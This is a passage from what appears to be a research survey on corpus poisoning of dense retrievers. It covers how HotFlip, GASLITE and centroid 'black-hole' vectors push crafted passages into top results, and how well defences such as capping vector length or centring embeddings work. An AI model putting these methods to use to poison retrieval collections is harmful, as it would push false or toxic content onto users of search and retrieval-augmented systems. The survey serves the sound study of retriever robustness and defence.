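Zhong and colleagues tested crafted passages of different lengths on the MS MARCO version of Contriever, using 50 passages each time. Passages of 10 tokens reached the top 20 for 63.5% of questions, and passages of 20 tokens, about the length of one sentence, did so for 81.6%. Passages of 50 and 100 tokens did no better (80.9% and 79.2%).

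The levelling-off may partly reflect longer passages getting fewer search steps per token. If every length got the same 5,000 steps, each position in a 10-token passage had 500 chances to change on average, compared with only 50 in a 100-token passage. Su and colleagues found that longer passages generally did better once the search had settled. Ben-Tov and Sharif, using a more efficient search on E5, saw gains up to about 200 tokens. Length matters more against ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one per passage. Against ColBERT, fifty 50-token passages reached the top 20 for 11.5% of questions, compared with 20.1% for fifty 250-token passages.

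Forcing the passage to carry a message has a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues fixed the opening as a false claim that the government is poisoning people with chemtrails, and let the search choose only the rest. On Contriever, the success rate at $k = 20$ fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for a single passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten. This fits the previous section's inequality, which shows that a constraint can only lower the best possible score. The higher rates are for passages that carry no message. Such passages can push good results down the page, but an attacker who wants to persuade anyone has to accept a lower rate or add more passages.

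The passages also worked in collections they were not made for. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages built from Natural Questions to eight other collections, again testing Contriever. The success rate at $k = 20$ was 94.1% for questions about finance, 90.0% for questions about COVID-19 research and 100% for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The lowest rate was 69.6% on ArguAna, where the queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words.

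The crafted passages might work on new questions because those questions resemble the old ones. To test this, the researchers found the training question most similar to each new query and inserted only the passage that worked best for that question. If resemblance explained the transfer, that passage alone should have succeeded nearly as often as all 50 together. On Natural Questions itself it did, with the success rate falling only from 99.4% to 93.9%. But the rate fell from 94.1% to 74.5% on the finance questions and from 76.1% to 25.2% on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. Many queries in the new collections therefore retrieved a passage aimed at a different kind of question. On Contriever, at least, the crafted passages seem to be close to queries in general as well as to their own targets.

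Results for other retrievers are less consistent. Su and colleagues used HotFlip to build one passage for ANCE from MS MARCO queries. It reached the top 20 for 76% of new MS MARCO queries and 84% of Quora questions, but only 12% of the finance questions.

### A better search and a smaller collection

Su and colleagues also improved the search. HotFlip picks a random position and looks for the best token to put there, so it can waste steps on a position where no replacement helps, then pick that position again. Their method, approximate greedy gradient descent, takes the few most promising replacements from every position and compares them all. If none of them helps, it moves on to the next few. In a test on Contriever with shortlists of equal length, the new method's shortlist included the best available replacement more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's included it less than 13% of the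 time.

The better shortlist made a clear difference only on ANCE. With a single 30-token passage, the success rate at $k = 20$ rose from 65.7% to 80.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. The differences on Contriever and DPR were small. For example, the rate for DPR trained on Natural Questions went from 2.0% to 2.2%. It therefore seems unlikely that the earlier attack did poorly on DPR only because HotFlip searches poorly.

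Su and colleagues' success rates for ANCE are far higher than Zhong and colleagues' 1.0%, although both studies used one HotFlip passage and counted the top 20 results. The main difference is that Su and colleagues tested on random samples of 10,000 passages instead of the full collection of 2.7 million. Most of the good answers are missing from such a small sample, so a mediocre score is enough to reach the top 20. Su and colleagues' adversarial passages were shorter and optimized with fewer search steps, which should, if anything, have weakened the attack. An attack success rate therefore means little without both the collection size and $k$.

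### First place for every known query

Ben-Tov and Sharif developed GASLITE to test how badly retrievers can fail under as strong an attack as possible. Like HotFlip, it estimates how replacing tokens will change the score and then checks the estimates, but it differs in three ways. It averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the passage, which makes the estimates more reliable. It replaces tokens in several positions for each gradient it computes. It also discards any list of tokens that would change when a retriever tokenizes the published text.

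The third change matters because, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the retriever's input tokens directly. A real attacker can only publish text. When Ben-Tov and Sharif converted the older attack's tokens to text before passing them to the retriever, its success at $k = 10$ for a single known query was 49% on Contriever and 35% on E5, although it still reached 100% on four other retrievers. The rates in the table above may therefore overstate the success of an attacker who publishes ordinary web pages.

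Every GASLITE passage in the main experiments also opens with a fixed message, and the search controls only the 100 tokens that follow. In the test with known queries, the message was a toxic remark unrelated to the query, and the attacker made one passage for each of 50 MS MARCO queries. On all nine retrievers, the crafted passage ranked first out of 8.8 million for every query. It also ranked in the top ten for every query on three newer retrievers, including two built on large language models.

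A crafted passage can outscore genuine ones even when vector length doesn't affect the score. The passage that scored 4.29 for the question about Hopalong Cassidy's horse was crafted for a retriever whose scores increase with vector length. E5 uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. On E5, another passage crafted for the same question scored 0.976, while the best genuine passage, which names the horse, scored 0.905.

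### Repeating the query instead

An attacker who knows the query could skip the search for high-scoring text and append the query to the message. Ben-Tov and Sharif used this naive attack as a baseline. Adding the query once brought the toxic statements into the top ten for 31% of queries on ANCE to 96% on Contriever, and into first place for 6% to 84%. Repeating the query until it filled the available space worked less well than adding it once.

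Like gibberish, readable text can rank first without answering the query. The baseline text, a rude remark followed by a question, ranked above every genuine answer for 84% of queries on a retriever called Arctic.

The search raises the score despite the unrelated message. On E5, the average cosine with the query was 0.69 for the toxic statement alone, 0.88 with the query added and 0.97 with the crafted tokens. The crafted tokens offset the statement's effect on the vector better than a copy of the query does.

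Repetition works poorly when the attacker does not know the exact wording of the queries. For queries on one subject, Ben-Tov and Sharif filled a passage with as many sample questions as would fit. That single passage made the top ten for 16% of new questions on Contriever and for none on the other eight retrievers. Joining questions together does not average their vectors, and the vector of the combined text evidently lies too far from the query centroid to rank well.

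### From one subject to any query

GASLITE did far better on the same task, where the attacker sees half the queries on a subject such as Harry Potter, mortgages or vaccines. The table shows the share of unseen queries with a crafted passage in the top ten. The first two columns are averages over eight subjects, and the last covers MS MARCO queries of every kind.

| Retriever | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | Any query, 100 passages |
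|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 99% | 100% | 54% |
| Arctic | 51% | 79% | 19% |
| E5 | 43% | 70% | 10% |
| ANCE | 29% | 61% | 13% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 25% | 56% | 6% |
| GTR-T5 | 17% | 45% | 3% |
| MiniLM | 12% | 38% | 0.9% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 5% | 27% | 0.5% |

For six of the nine retrievers, ten passages among 8.8 million were enough to appear in the results for most questions on a subject. Some of that success comes from popular questions that appear in similar words in both the attacker's half of the questions and the test half. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif kept just the 30% of test questions least like any the attacker had seen, the success rate fell only from 64% to 57% for questions about iPhones and from 72% to 59% for those about mortgages.

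It was much harder to make passages rank highly for arbitrary queries, as the centroid formula predicts. Even with ten times as many passages, the success rate stayed below 20% for seven of the nine retrievers.

A weak search could also have produced those low numbers. To measure the room for improvement, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect search by placing vectors at the centroids of the query clusters, without searching for text that would produce them. For queries on one subject, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever, so a better search for the same target would add little. For arbitrary queries, the gap was larger on several retrievers. The simulation also suggested that adding more passages would raise the success rate, so the last column shows the results for 100 passages, not the maximum possible.

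Contriever is an outlier throughout. Zhong and colleagues used it to test transfer to new collections, and later work on attacks often used it too. Anyone who knows the problem mainly from Contriever will overestimate how easily one passage can capture unrelated questions in other retrievers.

### Attacks without the weights

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker has the retriever's weights and uses them to search for the worst case. This design is well suited to showing that high-ranking unreadable text exists and can be found with a few hours of computing. It cannot show how often unreadable text ranks highly when nobody has optimised it against that retriever, because a search that examines half a million versions of a passage and keeps the best will find rare failures as well as common ones.

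The clearest evidence on this point comes from moving finished passages to another retriever. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models, such as the two versions of Contriever, and no transfer at all between different families. *Reproducing HotFlip* tried this with seven retrievers and got 0.0% for most pairs. Su and colleagues saw more transfer between some pairs, but their collections were small. If a string of odd words had some general appeal to dense retrievers, it should have survived the move. It mostly did not, which suggests that each crafted passage exploits the quirks of one network. (The passages made for Contriever also failed completely on BM25.)

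An attack can succeed against some retrievers without knowledge of the queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* also describes an attack that uses no queries and instead targets clusters of ordinary passages from the collection. When crafted passages amounted to 0.01% of the collection, they reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever. The two collections were small, so 0.01% was about one passage in ArguAna and six in the finance collection. The attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

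The search can also work without gradients. Su and colleagues replaced HotFlip's shortlist with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and kept whichever one raised the score most. This method needs only the similarity scores, so someone could in principle run it through a service that returns embeddings but keeps its weights private. It is less efficient than HotFlip, and in one comparison it needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30. With 150 candidates per step, a single passage reached the top 20 for 80% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, in the reduced collection of 10,000 passages. The figure was 31% on ANCE and 1.7% on DPR trained on Natural Questions.

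## Experiments that change word order and individual words

Text from a gradient-guided search differs from ordinary text in many ways at once, so it does not show which properties raise the score. Controlled experiments change one property at a time, such as word order, and measure how much the embedding or ranking changes.

Wang and colleagues found that reordering the words of the question "Which animal is the fastest?" barely changed its similarity to the original. Deleting either "animal" or "fastest" lowered the similarity substantially, while deleting either "is" or "the" had only a minor effect.

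This demonstration uses a single five-word question, and an easy one, because those words can hardly ask about anything else. The same may often be true of English sentences. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that finds the most probable order for a given set of words. They found that the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged into another sentence with substantially different information. A retriever that ignored word order would therefore lose little on ordinary text, and training would do little to correct it.

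A tiny change in cosine similarity can also alter the ranking, because competing passages sometimes have very similar scores. Tests on whole datasets capture this effect by measuring the search results themselves.

### Changes to the query

Most of these tests change only the query. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of each question from Natural Questions. DPR's top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which its top 20 passages included one with the answer, fell from 77.4% to 69.4%. BM25, which ignores word order, stayed at 62.3%. Word order therefore contributes something to DPR's results, but DPR kept about nine-tenths of its accuracy without it and still beat BM25.

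*Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) reports a similar experiment that shuffled the words in the questions during training. The shuffling did not hurt accuracy, even though word order can change a question's meaning, especially around words like "not".

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes on eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They measured the percentage drop in nDCG@10, a score for the top ten results that gives more credit for relevant passages ranked higher.

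| Change to the query | Example | Drop in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two words | "who back the doc in plays to the future" | About 3% for Contriever on Natural Questions, and more for several LLM-based retrievers |
| Misspell one word | "who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt" | For Contriever, about 24% on Natural Questions and 42% on MS MARCO |
| Replace one word with a synonym | "when did the apple iphone se arriving out" | 22–27% on MS MARCO |
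| Remove words such as "the" and "in" | "donkey talk bible" | 3–10% on MS MARCO, but about 20% for BGE-M3 on Natural Questions |

On Natural Questions, a single spelling mistake hurt Contriever's results about eight times as much as swapping two words. Similarly, word choice mattered much more than word order in Wang and colleagues' demonstration. Misspellings had less effect on three general-purpose LLM-based retrievers (Qwen3, Linq and GTE), which lost only 6–12% on MS MARCO. Their training data may have contained more typos, but the experiment does not establish this.

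The large drop for synonyms is more surprising, because dense retrievers are supposed to cope with different wording. However, some of the synonyms were poor, such as "arriving out", which is not English. MS MARCO queries also average only six words, so each word has a large effect. Rewording the entire query reduced retrieval performance by 13–20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words.

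The word-swap results suggest that Contriever ignores word order more than many newer retrievers do. In most large language models, each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so swapping two words changes the context for the tokens that follow. In GTE, each token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides, and GTE was about as stable as the older retrievers. But when Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 retriever to work this way, it did not become consistently more stable. They suggest that the conversion may need much more training than they gave it. The difference between old and new retrievers was also smaller and less consistent on MS MARCO and HotpotQA.

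### Changes to the passage

An attacker usually controls the passage and not the query, so these results are only indirectly relevant to corpus poisoning. *ABNIRML* (2020) describes a test that shuffled the words of passages and compared their scores with those of the originals. The result can range from −1, if the original always scores higher, to 1, if the shuffled version always does. Across 9,260 comparisons, the result was 0 for BM25, −0.38 for a BERT ranker, −0.72 for a ranker built on the language model T5, and −0.82 for a model called EPIC.

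These rankers clearly respond to word order, but none of them is a dense retriever of the kind discussed here. BERT and T5 served as rerankers, and EPIC represents a passage by weights on individual words. The test also measures how often one version of a passage outscores the other, but not by how much. An attacker only needs a passage to outrank the rest of the collection, and a shuffled passage could do that even if it always scored slightly below its original.

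*The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) found that a BERT reranker can perform about as well without normal word order if it is fine-tuned on reordered text. Rankers may therefore penalize shuffled passages partly because ordinary training includes only text in its normal order.

### Sentences with the opposite meaning

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models, including a version of Contriever, on small changes that reverse a sentence's meaning. A program converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, altered the graph and turned it back into a sentence. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". The researchers kept only the altered sentences that a separate model classified as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked a sample of 200 and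 agreed that the meaning had changed in almost every case.

The altered sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase for similarity to the original in 20.8% of cases where the program swapped roles, 29.2% where it added a negation and 31.0% where it replaced a word with its opposite. A method that only counted words would get most of the role swaps wrong, because the altered sentence reuses the original's words and most of the paraphrases use different ones. The models got about four in five of them right, so their vectors must contain some information about structure.

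Shared words still had a strong influence. On one set of sentences, where the true paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals, Contriever's combined accuracy score was 0.89. On a second set, with more varied wording, it fell to 0.52. The best model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated wording from meaning more directly. One test sentence was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" makes the instruction dangerous, but the embeddings of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Reversing an instruction often takes only a word or two, whereas restating it can replace nearly every word. In all 180 comparisons between reversals and restatements of this kind, the reversal moved the embedding less. When the two had equal word overlap with the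 original, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The study used only 80 sentence pairs, but it suggests that embeddings change when a sentence's meaning is reversed, and that differences in wording usually change them more. A passage that contradicts the right answer may therefore rank about as high as the answer itself, and it can be perfectly readable.

### Reading words back out of the vector

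Another way to learn what an embedding represents is to translate it back into words. *What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022) does this by passing DPR's final vectors through BERT's last layer, which turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. BERT used this layer to predict hidden words when it was learning language, but DPR's training neither uses nor changes it.

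The output generally made sense, though this was not guaranteed. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the most probable tokens included "justices" and "nine", neither of which is in the question. The vector appears to represent related words, and sometimes the answer, as well as the words in the text.

Ram and colleagues then looked at words that a question shares with the passage that answers it. On average, 63% of these words were among the top 20 tokens for the question's vector, and 53% were among those for the passage's. Before BERT was trained as a retriever, the figures were 16% and 8%. Training with the contrastive loss evidently led the encoders to emphasize the words that questions and passages share, even though the loss does not refer to individual words.

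This emphasis also seems to affect the ranking. For the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", DPR fails to find the right passage, and "michael" ranks low among the tokens for that passage's vector even though the name is in the title. The researchers call this "token amnesia". To correct for it, they added to each text's embedding a weighted sum of vectors for the words in that text. On a set of simple questions about people, places and things, this raised DPR's top-20 accuracy from 49.7% to 65.4%. BM25, which matches words, reached 71.4%.

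Retrievers built on large language models show the same pattern. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, projected the vectors from eight embedding models onto each model's vocabulary. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept". A search method that represented each passage only by its top tokens kept about 80% of the original retriever's performance.

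These experiments used ordinary text, but they suggest how an unreadable passage could score well. If the passage's vector corresponds to roughly the right list of words, it can be close to the query's vector even if the text doesn't form sentences, and the passage may not need to contain those words.

### Why BM25 resists a passage aimed at many queries

BM25 also scores a passage by a list of words, but it counts only the words that appear in the passage. Zhong and colleagues tried to attack it by optimizing 50 passages for groups of similar questions. The search produced only repetitive passages, such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. These passages had a 0% success rate against BM25 at $k = 20$, as did the passages made for Contriever.

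The formula for BM25 shows why. For a query $q$ and a passage $p$,

$$\text{BM25}(q, p) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_w + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in the passage, $|p|$ is the passage's length, and $L$ is the average passage length in the collection. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is higher for words that appear in fewer passages.

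Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 100,000 contain "what", 100 contain "dell" and 100 contain "curry". The weights are then about 2.3 for "what" and 9.2 for each of the names. If $k_1$ is 0.9 and passages are of average length, a passage that repeats "what" 50 times scores at most 4.3 points for a question about when Dell Curry retired, because repetition has diminishing returns. A passage that mentions "dell" and "curry" once each scores 18.4.

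With a lexical retriever, a passage needs a query's rare words to rank high for it, and 50 tokens can hold the rare words of only a few unrelated queries. Words that appear in many queries fit easily but add little to the score. A dense retriever doesn't have this limit, because a passage whose vector is near the query centroid can be close to hundreds of queries without containing their words.

The 0% result does not cover every attack on BM25. The search maximized the average score over a group of questions, which favors common words like "what". A passage full of rare words from one subject, such as mortgages, might do better against questions on that subject.

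BM25 is also much less safe when the attacker knows the query. A passage that repeats the query contains all of its words, including the rare ones, while a genuine answer may lack some. For example, a passage about Dell Curry might give the year of his last season without using the word "retire". Zhong and colleagues did not test this attack, but BM25's formula implies that a copy of the query would often score very well. Keyword stuffing, one of the oldest tricks for manipulating search engines, also works by repeating likely search terms.

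### Do dense retrievers just count words?

DPR's vectors reflect word order, so DPR is not just a word counter that also recognizes related words. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained dense models to imitate BM25, which ignores word order, using BM25's top results as the right answers. Shuffling the words in each question lowered DPR's top-20 accuracy by 8 percentage points but lowered the imitation models' accuracy by only 0.1 points, which shows that a single vector can represent words with almost no regard for their order.

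The imitators' rankings were also much more similar to BM25's than DPR's were. On a scale from 0 for completely different rankings to 1 for identical ones, their overlap with BM25 on Natural Questions was 0.51 and 0.60, while DPR's was 0.10. This is weaker evidence, because a word counter that recognized related words would also rank passages differently from BM25.

Adversarial passages are harder to explain by word counting. Like the basketball passage, they mix a few topical words with many unrelated to the questions. Zhong and colleagues' passage for a group of questions about songs and guitarists contains "vampire", "hurricane" and "textiles" but neither "song" nor "guitar". If only topical words mattered, a good search should have filled the passage with them. However, HotFlip is an imperfect search, so some of the odd words may be there only because it failed to find better ones.

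Two other results suggest that the odd words do contribute to the score. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, passages made for Contriever almost never worked on the version trained further on MS MARCO, although they should have if topical words explained the whole score. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments on E5, crafted tokens raised similarity to the query more than a copy of the query did, even though no other text could match the query's words better. A longer vector cannot explain this, because E5 uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

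*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of odd tokens in language models directly, by searching for garbled prompts that make a model respond as it would to a normal one. The garbled version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" kept the words "aerate soil" and surrounded them with fragments. It came much closer to the original's effect than a readable reconstruction by GPT-4 did, with a divergence of 3.7 compared with 19.4, where 0 would mean an identical effect.

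Shuffling the tokens affected model families differently, but in every family, replacing random tokens hurt the garbled prompts more than the normal ones. This suggests that even the strange fragments mattered. These prompts are only loosely comparable to adversarial passages in retrieval, because the prompts often worked on other models and adversarial passages mostly do not. Running the same replacement test on adversarial passages would show how much of their score comes from the words that seem irrelevant.

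## Comparisons across retrievers: vector length, narrow cones and hubs

An attack that captures almost every query on one retriever can fail almost completely on another. Researchers have linked this difference to the length of the vectors, how tightly they cluster in one range of directions, and the presence of hubs, which are vectors among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished retrievers, which also differ in size, age and training data. The main exception is vector length, which researchers have changed while keeping the rest of the retriever the same.

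### Capping the length of vectors

Zhong and colleagues noticed that their adversarial passages for Contriever had much longer vectors than ordinary Wikipedia passages. They suggest that one passage cannot point in the same direction as hundreds of different queries, so an attacker who wants a high dot product with all of them has to get most of it from the length of the passage's vector.

They tested this by capping the length of every passage vector while keeping its direction. If $E(p)$ is a passage's vector and $\alpha$ is the cap, the new vector is

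$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E(p)\,\frac{\min(\|E(p)\|,\ \alpha)}{\|E(p)\|}$$

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would make long vectors even longer. With a cap of 1.75, a vector of length 4 should shrink to 1.75, but the printed formula would stretch it to about 9.1. The mistake is probably only in the text, because stretching would have helped the attack, but the attack became weaker in the paper's test with 50 adversarial passages on Natural Questions.

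| Cap on length | Attack success rate (k = 20) | Top-20 accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Length ignored | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Capping vector length at 1.75 nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores length altogether, stopped the attack completely because the passages' directions alone were not good enough to beat legitimate passages. It also lowered accuracy the most, so the length of a Contriever vector seems to carry some information about relevance.

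These passages came from a search that rewarded length, and Zhong and colleagues report no new search against the capped retriever. An attacker who knew about the cap would concentrate on the vector's direction. In the closest test of this, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. They added a penalty for long vectors to their attack, GASLITE, and then removed every passage whose vector was longer than the longest legitimate one. With ten of the new passages, the attack reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries on a subject, compared with 100% for the unrestricted attack before any filtering. Limiting length therefore weakens the attack a great deal even when the attacker plans for the limit, although Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that better tuning would raise the 9.6%.

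An attacker can raise a passage's score much less on other dot-product retrievers than on Contriever. In the tests with one known query, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared a GASLITE passage with a toxic statement that had the query added to it. The GASLITE passage scored 2.5 times as high on Contriever and 1.5 times as high on the dot-product version of MPNet, but only 1% higher on ANCE. Even without the query, the toxic statement scored 698 on ANCE, against 719 for the GASLITE passage.

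A dot product does not always make a retriever easy to attack. With one passage aimed at one subject, GASLITE succeeded less often on ANCE (29%), which uses a dot product, than on E5 (43%), which uses cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif still find dot-product retrievers more vulnerable on the whole, and among dot-product retrievers, GASLITE did better where it produced longer vectors. The two versions of MPNet fit the overall pattern, with success rates of 25% for the dot product and 5% for cosine. But they were also trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity measure.

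### Narrow cones

Differences in vulnerability among retrievers that use cosine similarity need another explanation. The main candidate is anisotropy, which means that embeddings are concentrated in a narrow range of directions.

To measure how narrow a cone a retriever's vectors form, researchers usually embed many texts, draw pairs at random and average their cosines. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from each collection in their 2026 study of LLM-based retrievers. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about zero, and in 768 dimensions a typical pair's cosine would be within about 0.04 of zero. A high average means that the vectors form a cone and that even unrelated texts have a high cosine.

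On this measure, E5 has a narrow cone and MiniLM hardly has one. E5 was also the easier target for GASLITE, both for queries on one subject and for queries of every kind. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar tendency across their other retrievers. They hypothesize that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries that spread over a wider region, but they leave causation to future work. This caution is sensible because E5 and MiniLM also differ in other ways.

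E5 could also be the easier target because it is easier to find text that produces the vector an attacker wants. Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulated perfect attack skips that search by placing vectors directly at the centres of the query clusters, so it tests only whether there are vectors that would rank highly.

The retrievers still differed widely in this simulation, which uses no text, so a large part of the difference must come from where each retriever places queries and legitimate passages. For queries on one subject, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated success on every retriever, so the difficulty of finding suitable text can explain only a limited part of the variation. That difficulty may matter more when the attack targets queries of every kind, where GASLITE fell further short of the simulated success on several retrievers.

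The "perfect" vectors are perfect only in the sense that they have the highest possible average similarity to the queries. An attacker might reach the top ten more often by giving up on some queries to rank higher for others. For a dot-product retriever, no vector has the highest average score, because a longer one in the same direction always scores higher. The simulation is therefore most informative about retrievers that use cosine similarity.

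### Why a central vector becomes a hub

A narrow cone raises the scores of legitimate passages too, so it is not obvious why it should help an attacker. A rough model shows how it could. Suppose that every text has a vector of length 1 whose cosine with some central direction is $s$, and that the vectors otherwise spread evenly in 768 dimensions. The average cosine between two random texts is then $s^2$, but a vector at the centre has a cosine of $s$ with all of them. Its lead over a random text is

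$$s - s^2 = s(1-s)$$

Some random texts will score well above average by chance. In this model, their cosines with a given query have a standard deviation of about $0.036\,(1 - s^2)$.

| Average cosine between random texts | Cosine of the central vector with any text | Lead | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 9.2 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 12.3 |

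The highest-scoring of a million random texts would be nearly five standard deviations above the average. It would score well above the central vector in the first row and well below it in the other two. From the second row to the third, the central vector's lead shrinks, but the spread of the competing scores shrinks proportionally more. In this model, a narrower cone always gives the central vector a bigger relative advantage, as Ben-Tov and Sharif's hypothesis requires.

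The danger is smaller than the model predicts, because real competing passages are not random. If a collection contains a good answer, at least one passage is much closer to the query than a random passage would be. The central vector's advantage is mainly over the mediocre passages that fill the rest of the results.

Li, Zhou and colleagues, whose black-hole study inserted vectors near the centres of clusters, prove a related result for ordinary distance. If vectors come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the squared distance between two of them is on average about twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. In a few dimensions, some pairs are close together by chance, but in many dimensions, distances vary so little that a vector is rarely closer to another vector than to the centre. In their simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions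 and always was in 1,000.

Their theorem requires that the number of dimensions with real variation be large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors, and that no single direction dominate. They describe a violation of the second condition as strong anisotropy and conclude that anisotropy weakens hubs, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif seem to hypothesize the opposite.

But the two papers use the word for different things. Ben-Tov and Sharif measure how far the whole cloud of vectors lies to one side of the origin, while the theorem is about the shape of the cloud. In the rough model above, if texts varied in only 20 directions instead of 768, the central vector's lead of 0.25 in the second row would be only about 1.5 standard deviations, and competitors would often beat it by chance. A retriever's cloud can be both off-centre and badly stretched. The two effects then work against each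 other, so the average cosine alone will not predict how strong the retriever's hubs are.

### Vectors placed at the centre

Real embeddings broadly behave as the theory predicts. Li, Zhou and colleagues embedded passages from HotpotQA and measured how often a passage's nearest neighbour was a central vector rather than another passage. The centre of the whole collection lost its advantage as the collection grew, but the centres of small clusters of about 100 passages did not. By cosine similarity, a cluster centre was the nearest neighbour for more than 74% of passages at every collection size up to 100,000, and results were similar for new queries.

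This explains why the attack works so much better with clusters. When the inserted vectors made up about 1% of the collection, placing them all at the overall centre captured roughly 30% of the top-ten places. Placing them at more than 3,000 cluster centres captured 68–77% on HotpotQA, depending on the retriever, but less on other collections. On MS MARCO, it captured 55% for Contriever and about 30% for the newer retrievers BGE and GTE. The study's headline figure of roughly 80% is therefore close to its best case. One per cent of MS MARCO is about 88,000 vectors, far more than the 100 passages in Ben-Tov and Sharif's broadest test.

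A variation on the attack suggests why some crafted passages work on collections they were not made for. The researchers took queries from other public datasets, embedded them with the target's retriever, clustered the embeddings and inserted vectors at the cluster centres. These vectors took more than 30% of top-ten places on 10 of 14 collections, and 98.3% on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change. On several collections, they did better than vectors made from the target's own passages.

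This seems to happen because queries resemble one another in form. They are short and often phrased as questions, and the retrievers tend to place them in a region away from the passages. A vector in that region can be closer to a new query than any real passage is, even if the query is about something else. The attack did poorly on Quora, ArguAna, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID, the four collections where queries and passages overlap. In Quora, for example, both are questions.

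This partly matches what Zhong and colleagues found when they tested their Contriever passages on other collections, where the two lowest success rates were on ArguAna and SCIDOCS. But their passages reached the top 20 for 97.2% of queries on Quora, so the overlap of queries and passages cannot fully explain the results. They also ranked by dot product, so a passage vector's length could make up for a poor direction, while the black-hole attack used cosine, which ignores length.

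If the central position causes the problem, moving the centre should help. One method subtracts the collection's average vector from every vector, then rescales each one to length 1. On Contriever, this cut the attacker's share of the top ten from 77% to 1.7% on HotpotQA, from 55% to 12% on MS MARCO and from 53% to 10% on Natural Questions. Recall in the top ten dropped to 59–77%, which is too low for most search systems. A gentler method kept recall at 86–90% but left the attacker with at least 65% of the places.

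Like the cap on length, this experiment changes the suspected cause directly. It shows that the effect of the inserted vectors depended on their position relative to the centre, although the study reports no attack designed for the shifted vectors. The attack and the remedy also both operate on vectors, whereas an attacker who can only publish text has to find words whose vector falls in the right place. GASLITE's results suggest that this is often possible for queries on one subject.

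### Retrievers built on large language models

Most of the retrievers in these comparisons have about 110 million parameters. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues ran HotFlip on the same eight retrievers they used in their tests of altered queries. Six of the eight are built on large language models and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. They made 50-token adversarial passages from training queries and tested them on new queries, with five runs for each combination. The table gives the average share of test queries for which at least one of 50 adversarial passages reached the top 20.

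| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
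| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The biggest gap is between Contriever and the other seven retrievers. Contriever is the only one that uses the dot product. BGE-M3, which like Contriever is not built on a large language model, did about as well as DIVER on Natural Questions. Much of the apparent benefit of large language models may therefore come from cosine similarity, which would fit the effect of the cap on vector length.

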